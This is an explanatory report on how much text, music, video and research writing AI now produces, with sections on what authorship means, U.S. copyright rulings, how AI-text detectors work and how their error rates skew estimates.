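# How much AI systems produce AI and other content without human authors, and whether that makes them a successor species

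## What it means to produce something without a human author

AI-generated content is text, images, sound, video or computer code that an AI model produces wholly or mainly by itself, usually in response to a short written instruction, or prompt, from a person. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a measurable part of the web, and software companies use them to write programs. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Some people claim that AI is becoming a new species that will replace humanity. Judging these claims requires measuring how much AI produces and defining what it means for something to have no human author.

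The owner of a kitchen website might type one sentence asking a chatbot for 800 words on how to descale a kettle, then post the result without reading it. It is not obvious who made that article. The model produced every word, but the article would not exist without her request, she published it on her site, and readers will complain to her if the advice ruins a kettle.

The question is awkward because "making" covers five jobs that one person often does together: setting the aim (the subject and the readers), writing the article, checking whether it is right, deciding to release it, and answering for it afterwards. Answering for it may mean correcting an error, taking the blame or paying damages. Authorship here means the human contribution across all five jobs. The kitchen owner set the aim, released the article and answers for it. The model wrote the article, and nobody checked it.

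In *More than half of new articles on the internet are being written by AI*, Agnellini (2025), a lecturer in digital and data studies who is not a native English speaker, reports that he often has AI refine his language before a draft goes to an editor. The AI's edits would sometimes change his meaning, and he has learned to watch for them. He also describes a middle case, in which a writer drafts a few lines, has AI expand them and then reshapes the result. All these texts contain machine-made wording, and readers may not be able to tell them apart, because the finished page doesn't show who chose the subject or whether anyone checked the facts. The useful question for web text, software and new AI models is therefore which of the five contributions AI has taken over, and how completely.

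Being accountable for a work is different from writing or checking it, because a model can't become accountable by getting more skilled. Courts, employers and readers would have to be willing and able to hold it to account.

### A scale from no AI to no human

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposes a way to grade how much of a piece of work AI does. The method is based on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its entries for computer research are too broad to show much. Epoch therefore listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, the work of making new AI models, and rated each from 0 to 5.

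| Level | Epoch's term | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then, with a lookup or a polished draft; people work as before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
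| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

One job on Epoch's list is monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and fixing problems as they emerge. At AL3, an engineer notices that the error rate has jumped and asks an AI system to read the logs. It finds a likely cause and writes a fix. The engineer decides whether to believe the diagnosis, asks for a second test and applies the fix herself. At AL4, she asks the system in the evening to keep the run working properly. It monitors the measurements, traces the fault and prepares the fix, while she checks in, corrects its mistakes and approves what it proposes. At AL5, the system finds the fault, decides what to do, and tests and applies a fix without any person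 asking it to or taking part.

The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, and its researchers call them quite subjective. They also warn that a list of today's human tasks may not be relevant if future AI systems make progress differently. For example, systems that can pass information to each other directly may never need to write a summary memo.

By Epoch's wording, the kettle article comes close to AL5, the top of the scale, because no person took part in the writing after the opening sentence. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rates its own research on the same scale. According to a September 2026 report in the newspaper Mint, Anthropic says a system at AL5 would itself identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. The kettle article falls short of that description because a person chose the subject and posted the text. Calling work autonomous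 can mean that nobody checked it or that nobody asked for it, and a claim about automation can sound much larger than it is if a reader confuses the two. The scale does not cover who is responsible for the result.

### How people build a language model

A primer from Harvard's Belfer Center defines a large language model as a program that generates text, typically by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its makers begin with pretraining, in which they collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and have the program repeatedly guess how each passage continues. After each batch of guesses, the training software compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Understanding AI*, a software developer's introduction to the subject, likens this process to a loop that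 runs many times and turns many small knobs, as many as 70 billion in one of the models it mentions. The program acquires whatever grammar and history it has through these adjustments, without anyone writing the rules or facts into it.

A pretrained model continues text, so developers use post-training to teach it to answer questions. They give the model many examples of tasks with correct responses, a step that the Belfer Center's primer lists as instruction tuning. They then have it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts, adjusting the model to make similar answers more likely. The reward may come from a person who compares two answers, from another model, or from an automatic test, such as whether code runs. During or after this training, the developers test what the model can do and what harm it could do, and the company decides whether to release it.

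Real projects don't divide neatly into these stages. Epoch AI decided against sorting its task list by stage of training, partly because a job such as writing code for experiments occurs in several stages. The stages also require a lot of engineering, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. The five contributions apply here too. People can write the example answers or have an older model write them, and they can grade the new model's attempts or have software do it.

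An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each step. Ordinary software surrounds the model and treats some of its output as commands, such as to run a search, open a file or start a program. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then generates the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or a limit stops it. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Agents make it less clear who sets the aim, because a person may ask only for a faster program, and the agent's output then settles many smaller aims along the way, such as which part to rewrite and which test to trust.

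### Who can be an author in American law

American courts have had to decide whether a machine can be an author under copyright law, because copyright initially belongs to a work's author. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner, and stated on the form that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed that decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human being to have authored the work "in the first instance".

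The Copyright Act does not define "author". Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, inferred the meaning from the Act's provisions about authors. Authors can own property. Their copyright lasts for their lifetime plus seventy years, and a widow, widower or child can inherit their right to end a transfer of it. They sign documents and have a domicile, and when two of them write a joint work, they intend their parts to merge. The Act refers to machines as things that people use. The court did not make any one of these attributes a condition of authorship. It noted that copyright protected works by married women in the nineteenth century, although the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The court based its conclusion on the statute as a whole and on how people understood computers around the time the Act passed, when a commission created by Congress described the computer as an inert instrument,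 like a camera or a typewriter. That description is a poor fit for an agent that works for hours on one instruction. The judges accepted that more capable machines might come, and left the questions those machines would raise to Congress and the Copyright Office.

Thaler also pointed out that companies can be authors under the rule on work made for hire. The court replied that the statute says only that an employer is "considered the author" of what a human employee created. The court declined to hear his other argument, that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court turned down his appeal without comment on 2 March 2026. The refusal leaves the ruling in place, but the law firm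 Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) that the Court may still take up human authorship in another case.

So a machine cannot be the author, but how much a person must do to become one is still in dispute. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that copyright covers AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. Someone who creatively rearranges or alters the output can qualify, and so can someone whose own drawing or text remains perceptible in it. A prompt alone is not enough, because it does not give the person sufficient control over the output. The Office based that conclusion on the tools generally available at the time, so tools that give more control could change it.

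Jason Allen is asking a Colorado federal court to recognise him as the author of an image he made with Midjourney, an image generator. He used more than 600 prompts to obtain the image, retouched it and won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Brooks (2026), in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, summarises his argument that so much refinement shows originality, and that using AI is no different from using a camera, whose pictures the Supreme Court long ago accepted as the work of the photographer. The U.S. Copyright Office argues in its January reply, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that Allen supplied ideas and then picked a favourite among the results, and that no amount of effort in doing so makes him the author of what the software drew. The Office adds that he could probably have registered his own alterations if he had agreed to disclaim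 the rest, and that it has registered thousands of works that people created using AI.

The main question is whether repeated choosing amounts to control. A photographer does not draw the picture either, but she decides where to stand and when to press the shutter, and the camera records what is in front of it. The Midjourney user cannot foresee the image in that way, but the one he keeps after 600 rounds depends a good deal on his taste. The court had not ruled by late November 2026, when *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) described the case as pending, with both sides asking for judgment without a trial. A second suit, described in Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), began in May 2026. It concerns an image Ankit Sahni made by having AI software render his own photograph of a sunset in the style of van Gogh, so the judge will have to consider his photograph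 as well as his instructions.

In the Office's view, the kettle article has no copyright at all because its owner contributed only a one-sentence prompt and changed nothing. She is still responsible for the article. In copyright law, then, "no human author" means that no human shaped the expression, but a person still wanted and published many of the works that fit the phrase.

### Why journals refuse AI as an author

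Scientific journals also keep AI off the list of authors, but for a different reason. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects an author to contribute substantially to the research, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. A model might well supply the research and the draft, but it cannot accept accountability. If someone later finds a false figure, the editor has nobody to question or sanction. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, takes the same view and adds that a program cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Both bodies allow researchers to use AI if they disclose it. If a journal accepts a paper that a model wrote from start to finish, the paper will carry only human names, so bylines cannot be used to count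 such papers.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI makes much of the world's content is about quantity. The kettle article counts towards it, and so would a million more like it, even if people had requested them all and built the model without help from AI.

The claim that AI makes AI concerns a much smaller body of work, the research and engineering inside AI companies. The modest form of the claim is that AI contributes to this work, and the ambitious form is that AI does all of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, and that some observers see this as evidence that fully automated research is on the way. The use of AI in the pipeline can be observed today, but full automation is a forecast. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better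 AI that then does the same, is also a forecast if it means a loop with no human in it.

Whether AI is a new species that will take humanity's place depends on what one means by a species, and on whether AI systems could maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Producing a high share of web pages or code does not make AI such a species, since printing presses and compilers also produce vast amounts of material and nobody thinks of them as successors to humanity.

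## How much of the written web is made by AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Other studies from the same year give figures of 10% and about 50%. Much of the difference is because the studies count different sets of pages. All of them also depend on detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI produced it, and detectors make enough mistakes to distort a count badly.

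### How detectors work

One common kind of detector is a trained classifier. Its developers collect texts by people and by language models, then adjust a program to tell them apart. Pangram Labs, a detection company, built its free detector, Open Pangram, this way, training a small language model on human, AI-edited and AI-generated examples. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and whoever runs it sets the minimum score that counts as AI.

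Another kind of detector needs no labelled examples. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word of a text. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. But a person's recipe or legal notice can be just as predictable, and an odd prompt can make a chatbot's answer hard to predict. A detector called Binoculars is meant to allow for this by using two closely related models. It divides the text's perplexity under one model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how badly that model predicts the words the other would choose. A low ratio means the text's words are about as predictable as the ones a model would have chosen, and Binoculars flags the text.

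The two methods can disagree sharply, so a researcher's choice of detector partly determines what counts as AI text. Visokay and colleagues tested both on the RAID benchmark, where each caught about 72% of the English texts written entirely by AI. But Open Pangram flagged 94% of the essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, while Binoculars flagged only 34%.

### Why the flagged share is not the true share

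Detectors can miss AI text or flag human text. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of AI-made items that a detector flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of human-made items that it leaves alone. If p is the prevalence, the true share of AI-made items in a collection, then the share that the detector flags, q, has two parts:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the AI text that it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

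p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% flags 10% of a collection, the share that is AI-made is (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.87, which is about 8%. In a collection of 10,000 pages, about 805 would be AI-made, and the detector would flag 724 of them. It would also flag 276 of the 9,195 human-written pages, so more than a quarter of its 1,000 flags would be wrong.

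The correction can also raise the figure. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI texts in a benchmark of languages other than English. If a detector with that sensitivity and a specificity of 99% flagged 10% of a collection, the true share would be about 25%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. Such a detector flags human and AI text equally often, so its flags carry no information.

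The arithmetic is easy once both of a detector's error rates are known, but those rates are unknown for the web. Nobody has a labelled sample of it, and a detector that does well on student essays may do badly on hotel listings.

### An estimate for the whole crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues deal with this problem by using old web pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives a large sample of the public web about once a month, and they took pages from 71 of its snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They treated every flag in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a false alarm, since few people were publishing text from language models then. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only old pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. As a check, they ran Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

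The researchers' sample contains 5.1 million pages. A simple random draw would have included few pages from major sites, so they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. They used all of the top tier's domains, which number only about 900 and include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. They drew domains at random from the other tiers, then pages at random within each domain. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, around 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on anything shorter.

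They then fitted a Bayesian model, a statistical method that starts with plausible ranges for unknown quantities and narrows them to fit the data. The unknowns were the prevalence in each group of pages and the error rates of Open Pangram and Binoculars. They used the old snapshots as evidence about specificity and benchmark collections as evidence about sensitivity, then weighted each group by the number of pages it has on the crawlable web. The estimate for August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, meaning that under the model there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

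The share hardly changed before early 2023. It then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

AI text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier and 27.5% in the lowest, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers hold 70% of the pages and account for nearly 79% of the increase in AI text since the end of 2021. The estimate was also higher for .com addresses (29.5%) than for .org (14.6%) or .edu and .gov (about 6%).

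The share was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. The second figure is much less certain because only one detector, Open Pangram, scored those pages, and it missed most of the AI text in the non-English benchmark. Under other reasonable settings of the model, this estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%.

The overall estimate is steadier, but its narrow interval understates how much it depends on assumptions about the detectors. Fifteen versions of the model that let the error rates shift once after 2021 gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no such shift gave 27.7%, though it fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial that let specificity drift from one snapshot to the next, the final figure fell to between 9% and 22%, with a decline towards the end. The main estimate depends on the assumption that specificity changed only once, which can't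 be checked from the flags alone because a rising number of them could mean more AI text or a detector that has become worse at recognising human text.

Using two detectors also adds little because, by the model's estimate, Binoculars was close to useless at telling AI pages from human ones on the real web. The results therefore depend mostly on Open Pangram. Pangram gave the researchers free credits for its commercial detector, but they say it had no part in their decisions.

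### Why other studies find 10% and 50%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot and 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The 35% figure in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which 10% to 15% of pages have. Blogs and news sites are probably more likely to include one than a plumber's home page, so the figure may not hold for all recent pages. Pew flagged any page with a detector score of 0.2 or more and did not correct for detector errors. The same method flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew attributes mostly to false alarms.

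For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite studied only articles. It took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. An article counted as AI if the detector judged it to be mostly AI-made. The share of AI articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

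Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of the articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. They also missed, on average, less than 2% of 6,000 test articles that the researchers had generated with a model. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate only from 49.9% to about 49.6%. But Graphite did not test AI-generated articles that a person had then rewritten, so the detectors may miss more on the real web.

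| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text; written or edited by AI; corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age; flagged as written or substantially edited by AI | July 2026 | 10% |
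| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, pages dated since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles of at least 100 words; mostly AI | January to March 2026 | 50% |

Much of the difference between Pew's 10% and Graphite's 50% comes from the age of the pages. Pew's 10% includes old pages that are still online, so a page someone wrote in 2012 counts as human-written in every new snapshot that includes it. Graphite counts only new articles. Pew's 35% falls between the two because it covers all pages dated since late 2022, including those from months when few people used chatbots for writing, and because some of those pages are not articles.

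Pew flagged 10% of English pages as AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 33%, even though both used the same detector, Open Pangram, on pages from the same archive, one month apart. Much of the difference seems to come from the text each team gave the detector. Pew used the body text of every page it sampled. Visokay and colleagues used software to isolate the main text and dropped any page with too little of it, which removed about 42% of all captures over the years. They calculate that without those steps Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. That is still above Pew's figure, and the teams' different thresholds for flagging a page may explain some of the remaining gap.

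### Has AI writing levelled off?

Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has been growing faster than before over nearly the same period. Both could be right, because Graphite measures only additions to the web rather than everything on it.

If 10% of an archive's pages are AI-made, and each year it replaces a fifth of its pages with new ones, half of them AI-made, the AI share will be 18% after one year, about 24% after two and about 30% after three. The share rises even though the mix of new pages stays the same.

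But growth in this example slows from 8 points in the first year to about 5 in the third, because the archive's mix gets closer to that of the new pages. Visokay and colleagues find that growth sped up, even on English-only pages, where it rose from 6.7 points a year to 10.8. A flat share of new articles therefore can't explain the acceleration by itself.

AI may have spread to kinds of page that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions and the home pages of small firms. That would fit with so much of the growth coming from little-known sites, though neither study sorts its results by kind of page. People may also have started adding or rewriting pages faster. Finally, Open Pangram may have become more likely to flag human writing as AI, perhaps because people have picked up phrases from chatbots.

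Pew's uncorrected figures show a similar acceleration. The share of .com pages flagged was 5.5% in the first half of 2025, 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in 2026 up to July. Since Pew also used Open Pangram, its figures would share any such error. The growth in AI text since 2022 is far too large for detector error to explain, but the recent acceleration is less certain.

### Newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier commercial version of Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in total.

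Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which benefits if its detector looks reliable. But the researchers tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged only 5. False alarms at that rate would account for very little of the 9%.

The share of articles that the detector flagged varied widely. It was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was above 15% at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst. At Advance Publications, the detector flagged 81% of weather reports, and the company discloses that it uses AI for those. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters.

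The share was also much higher in other languages, mainly Spanish, than in English (31% against 8%). Russell and colleagues tested whether machine translation was setting off the detector by having a model translate 300 articles into twelve languages. Translation usually made the detector less likely to flag a text, so it is an unlikely explanation for the gap, though they tried only one translation system and no human translators.

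The detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2025. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%.

### How much of it people read

These studies count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it. None of them measures the AI share of what people read, but some of the evidence suggests it is lower than the AI share of what is published.

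The newspaper audit found the least AI text in the papers with the largest circulations. On the wider web, PageRank is a rough measure of exposure, since it can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a domain. The top tier in the study by Visokay and colleagues holds about 4% of pages but 30% of the total PageRank score, averaged over all the snapshots. Weighting the tiers by that score instead of by their number of pages would lower the overall AI share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. However, real readers mostly don't follow links at random, and many arrive from search engines or social media.

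Graphite reports that AI articles mostly do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suspects that this is why publishers stopped increasing their output. It also suspects that these articles get less traffic than human-written ones, but it did not measure traffic. Graphite sells advice on appearing in search results, so independent figures would be more persuasive.

### The forecast of 90% by 2026

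People often cite Europol, the European Union's police agency, for a forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. The figure appears in Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, but Europol did no measurement or modelling to reach it. Europol attributed the estimate to experts and referred to a 2020 book on deepfakes by the commentator Nina Schick. It also wrote only that as much as 90% of content might be synthetic, which is more cautious than many later versions of the claim.

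That year has come, and no count of web text is near the forecast level. The share is about a quarter of all pages with enough text to judge, a third of English-only ones and half of new English articles. The forecast was wrong by a wide margin for the written web, although growth since 2022 has been very fast. It was about online content in general, including video and images, which these studies do not cover. The studies also miss most social media posts, because Common Crawl does not collect pages behind a login and very short texts fall below the 500-character limit.

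### Mistakes about individual writers

An error rate that hardly affects a count of millions of pages can still do a lot of harm when a teacher or editor uses a detector to judge one person. Suppose 20 of 1,000 student essays are AI-made, and the detector has the 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity from the earlier example. It catches 18 of the 20 but also flags about 29 of the 980 human-written essays, so roughly six in ten of the students it flags wrote their own essays.

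Detectors may also wrongly flag the writing of some groups more often than others. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism forums had shorter posts, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

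These differences are small. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from where people posted, and they could not rule out that some of the posts really were AI-made. Their detector was designed to recognise GPT-2, which was years out of date by then, so the result may not hold for current detectors. They also report that earlier research found several detectors more likely to flag text by people writing in English as a second language, whose word choices tend to be more predictable. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that it found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words.

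Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old bilingual web pages as AI-written, but probably not because of the same bias. The errors cluster on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. Pangram's commercial detector made almost no such errors on the old pages it checked.

Even when a detector is accurate, a writer has no easy way to disprove a claim that their work is AI-generated. In October 2026, days after giving the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review when a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, note that the author denies using AI and that the organisers had not reached a conclusion.

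### What a detector cannot show

A detector analyzes only the finished text, so it gives evidence about just one of the five jobs that make up authorship, the writing. Even there, its score does not measure how much a model contributed. Visokay and colleagues tested this on texts for which they knew the proportion written by AI. Two Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the words. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged fewer than half of the documents in which AI had written more than three-quarters of the words.

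A detector would give the kitchen website owner's article the same score if she had tested every step on her own kettle before posting it, without changing the text. Russell and colleagues say they cannot infer what AI did in the articles labelled as mixed, where it might have corrected a reporter's grammar or written half the story. They also found an article in a California paper, the *Calexico Chronicle*, that the detector judged to be human-written except for a quotation, which the reporter had probably received from a source who used a chatbot.

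Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that the detector had labelled as AI-generated and 100 it had labelled as human for invented quotations, wrong figures and other false claims. They found at least one in 41% of the AI group and 5% of the human group. Many of the AI articles were evidently published without anyone catching the errors. Readers would have had little warning, since in a separate sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper, only seven authors had disclosed that they used AI.

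## AI-made music, video, research papers and social media posts

### Music

Generated music is easier to detect than generated text, because music generators leave artifacts that listeners usually can't hear and that real recordings rarely contain. Deezer, a French streaming service, has used a detector for these artifacts since January 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones. These figures come from Deezer itself, which licenses the detector to other firms, but even error rates ten times as high would barely change the results.

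The table counts only tracks made entirely by AI. The 2025 figures come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The January 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and the latest come from The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*.

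| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | – |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |
| November 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% | – |

These rounded figures imply that Deezer received about 90,000 other tracks a day in both January 2025 and June 2026. The AI tracks have added to other music without replacing it.

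AI tracks make up a far larger share of uploads than of plays, partly because uploads are all new, while plays are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of songs people already know. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and credits this policy for their low share of plays.

Many of the tracks were never meant for listeners. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, as the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO explains, so anyone who fakes plays takes money from other artists. Fraudsters used to have bots play a few songs over and over, which platforms could spot. *Müzik sektöründe yapay zekâ dolandırıcılığı patladı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, describes how they can now generate hundreds of thousands of songs and have fewer bots play each one, so that each song gets only a few plays.

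Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the 85% still held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of all streams. This figure doesn't show that 85% of AI tracks, or of the people who upload them, are fraudulent, because a minority of tracks played heavily by bots could account for most of the fraudulent plays.

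People may listen to more AI-made music on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-made track in their library. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large library was enough to count, so the 57% is weak evidence of how often people play such music. Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms. What comes next for artists?* notes that no other major service has published figures comparable to Deezer's.

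Even a "fully AI-generated" track is usually uploaded by a person who wanted the song or the royalties. In the fraud cases, software both makes and plays the music, and a person collects the money. Deezer's count excludes songs that musicians made with some help from AI, which its chief executive told Reuters are harder to detect.

### Video

TikTok's and YouTube's software chooses most of what a new user sees. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and sorted the first 500 videos that appeared. It classed 294 of them, or 59%, as AI slop, a slang term for careless, low-quality AI content. The figures date from May 2026.

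Kapwing counted a video if it obviously used AI-made visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-made script and voiceover. The count includes obviously artificial videos that somebody made with care, as well as some footage that people filmed, but it leaves out AI video good enough to pass as real. So the 59% is only a rough guide to how much of the feed was AI-made.

It also comes from one account. Each video in a feed can depend on how the user reacted to earlier ones, so 500 videos from one feed are much weaker evidence than one video from each of 500 feeds. In an earlier Kapwing test on YouTube, 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-made. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that the first 16 had no AI content and the share then climbed steadily, so the result depended on where Kapwing stopped. News Anyway's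 *Social Platforms Tighten Rules on AI Slop* (2026) reported this as 21% of "YouTube's feed", which a single new account cannot establish.

Kapwing also sorted 10,742 videos featured under popular TikTok tags. The AI share was 57% for children's videos and about 35% for science and education, but below 2% for fitness, music and fashion. AI videos seem to be most common where an animation with a voiceover is enough, and least common where viewers want to watch a real person do something.

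*Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts published by six AI video generators and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, far more than any feed test can cover. Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion of these. The researchers also copied the public feed of OpenAI's Sora for 54 days in early 2026 and recorded 3.3 million videos, each with the prompt that produced it. The totals count videos that were generated, many of which may never have appeared on a social platform.

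A person can contribute nothing to a video but a prompt and the decision to post it. Some creators do more. Jonathan Laramy runs a TikTok history channel that is his own project, although it has an AI presenter called Chloe and, according to Kapwing, AI-written scripts. He presents it as a way to bring history to life, and viewers have criticised its inaccuracies.

### Research papers

A detector judges one document at a time. Liang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much of a whole collection is AI-written without deciding which documents are. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sets out the steps. The researchers first measure how often each word occurs in text that people wrote, which gives a human distribution, P. They then have a language model paraphrase the same text and measure the words again, which gives an AI distribution, Q. They treat any new collection as a mixture of the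 two:

(1 − α)P + αQ

The weight α is the AI share. The researchers choose the value of α that makes the sentences in the new collection most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation.

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences in a new collection. A mixture of 75% human and 25% AI sentences would produce that 4%, so α, the estimated AI share, is 25%. In practice the researchers use many words at once and choose the α that best fits them all.

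The weakness of the method is Q, because models favour different words and the prompt also affects word choice. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two teams applied mixture models of this kind to computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%. *Beyond Via* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by splitting the AI part of the mixture among several models and prompts. P can also be wrong, since a word that is rare in one field may be common in another. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by comparing a common human baseline with separate ones for each country and field.

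Holzwarth and colleagues avoid Q altogether. They began with 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", whose use jumped after chatbots arrived, and counted how many biomedical papers contained them. Their sample was 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They projected the trend from 2018 to 2022 forward to estimate p, the share of papers that would contain a word if nobody used AI. If q is the share that actually contain it, the share of papers with AI assistance is at least

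(q − p) / (1 − p)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. At least 25% of the abstracts (0.17 / 0.67) therefore had help from AI. This is a minimum because the formula assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word, and many do not.

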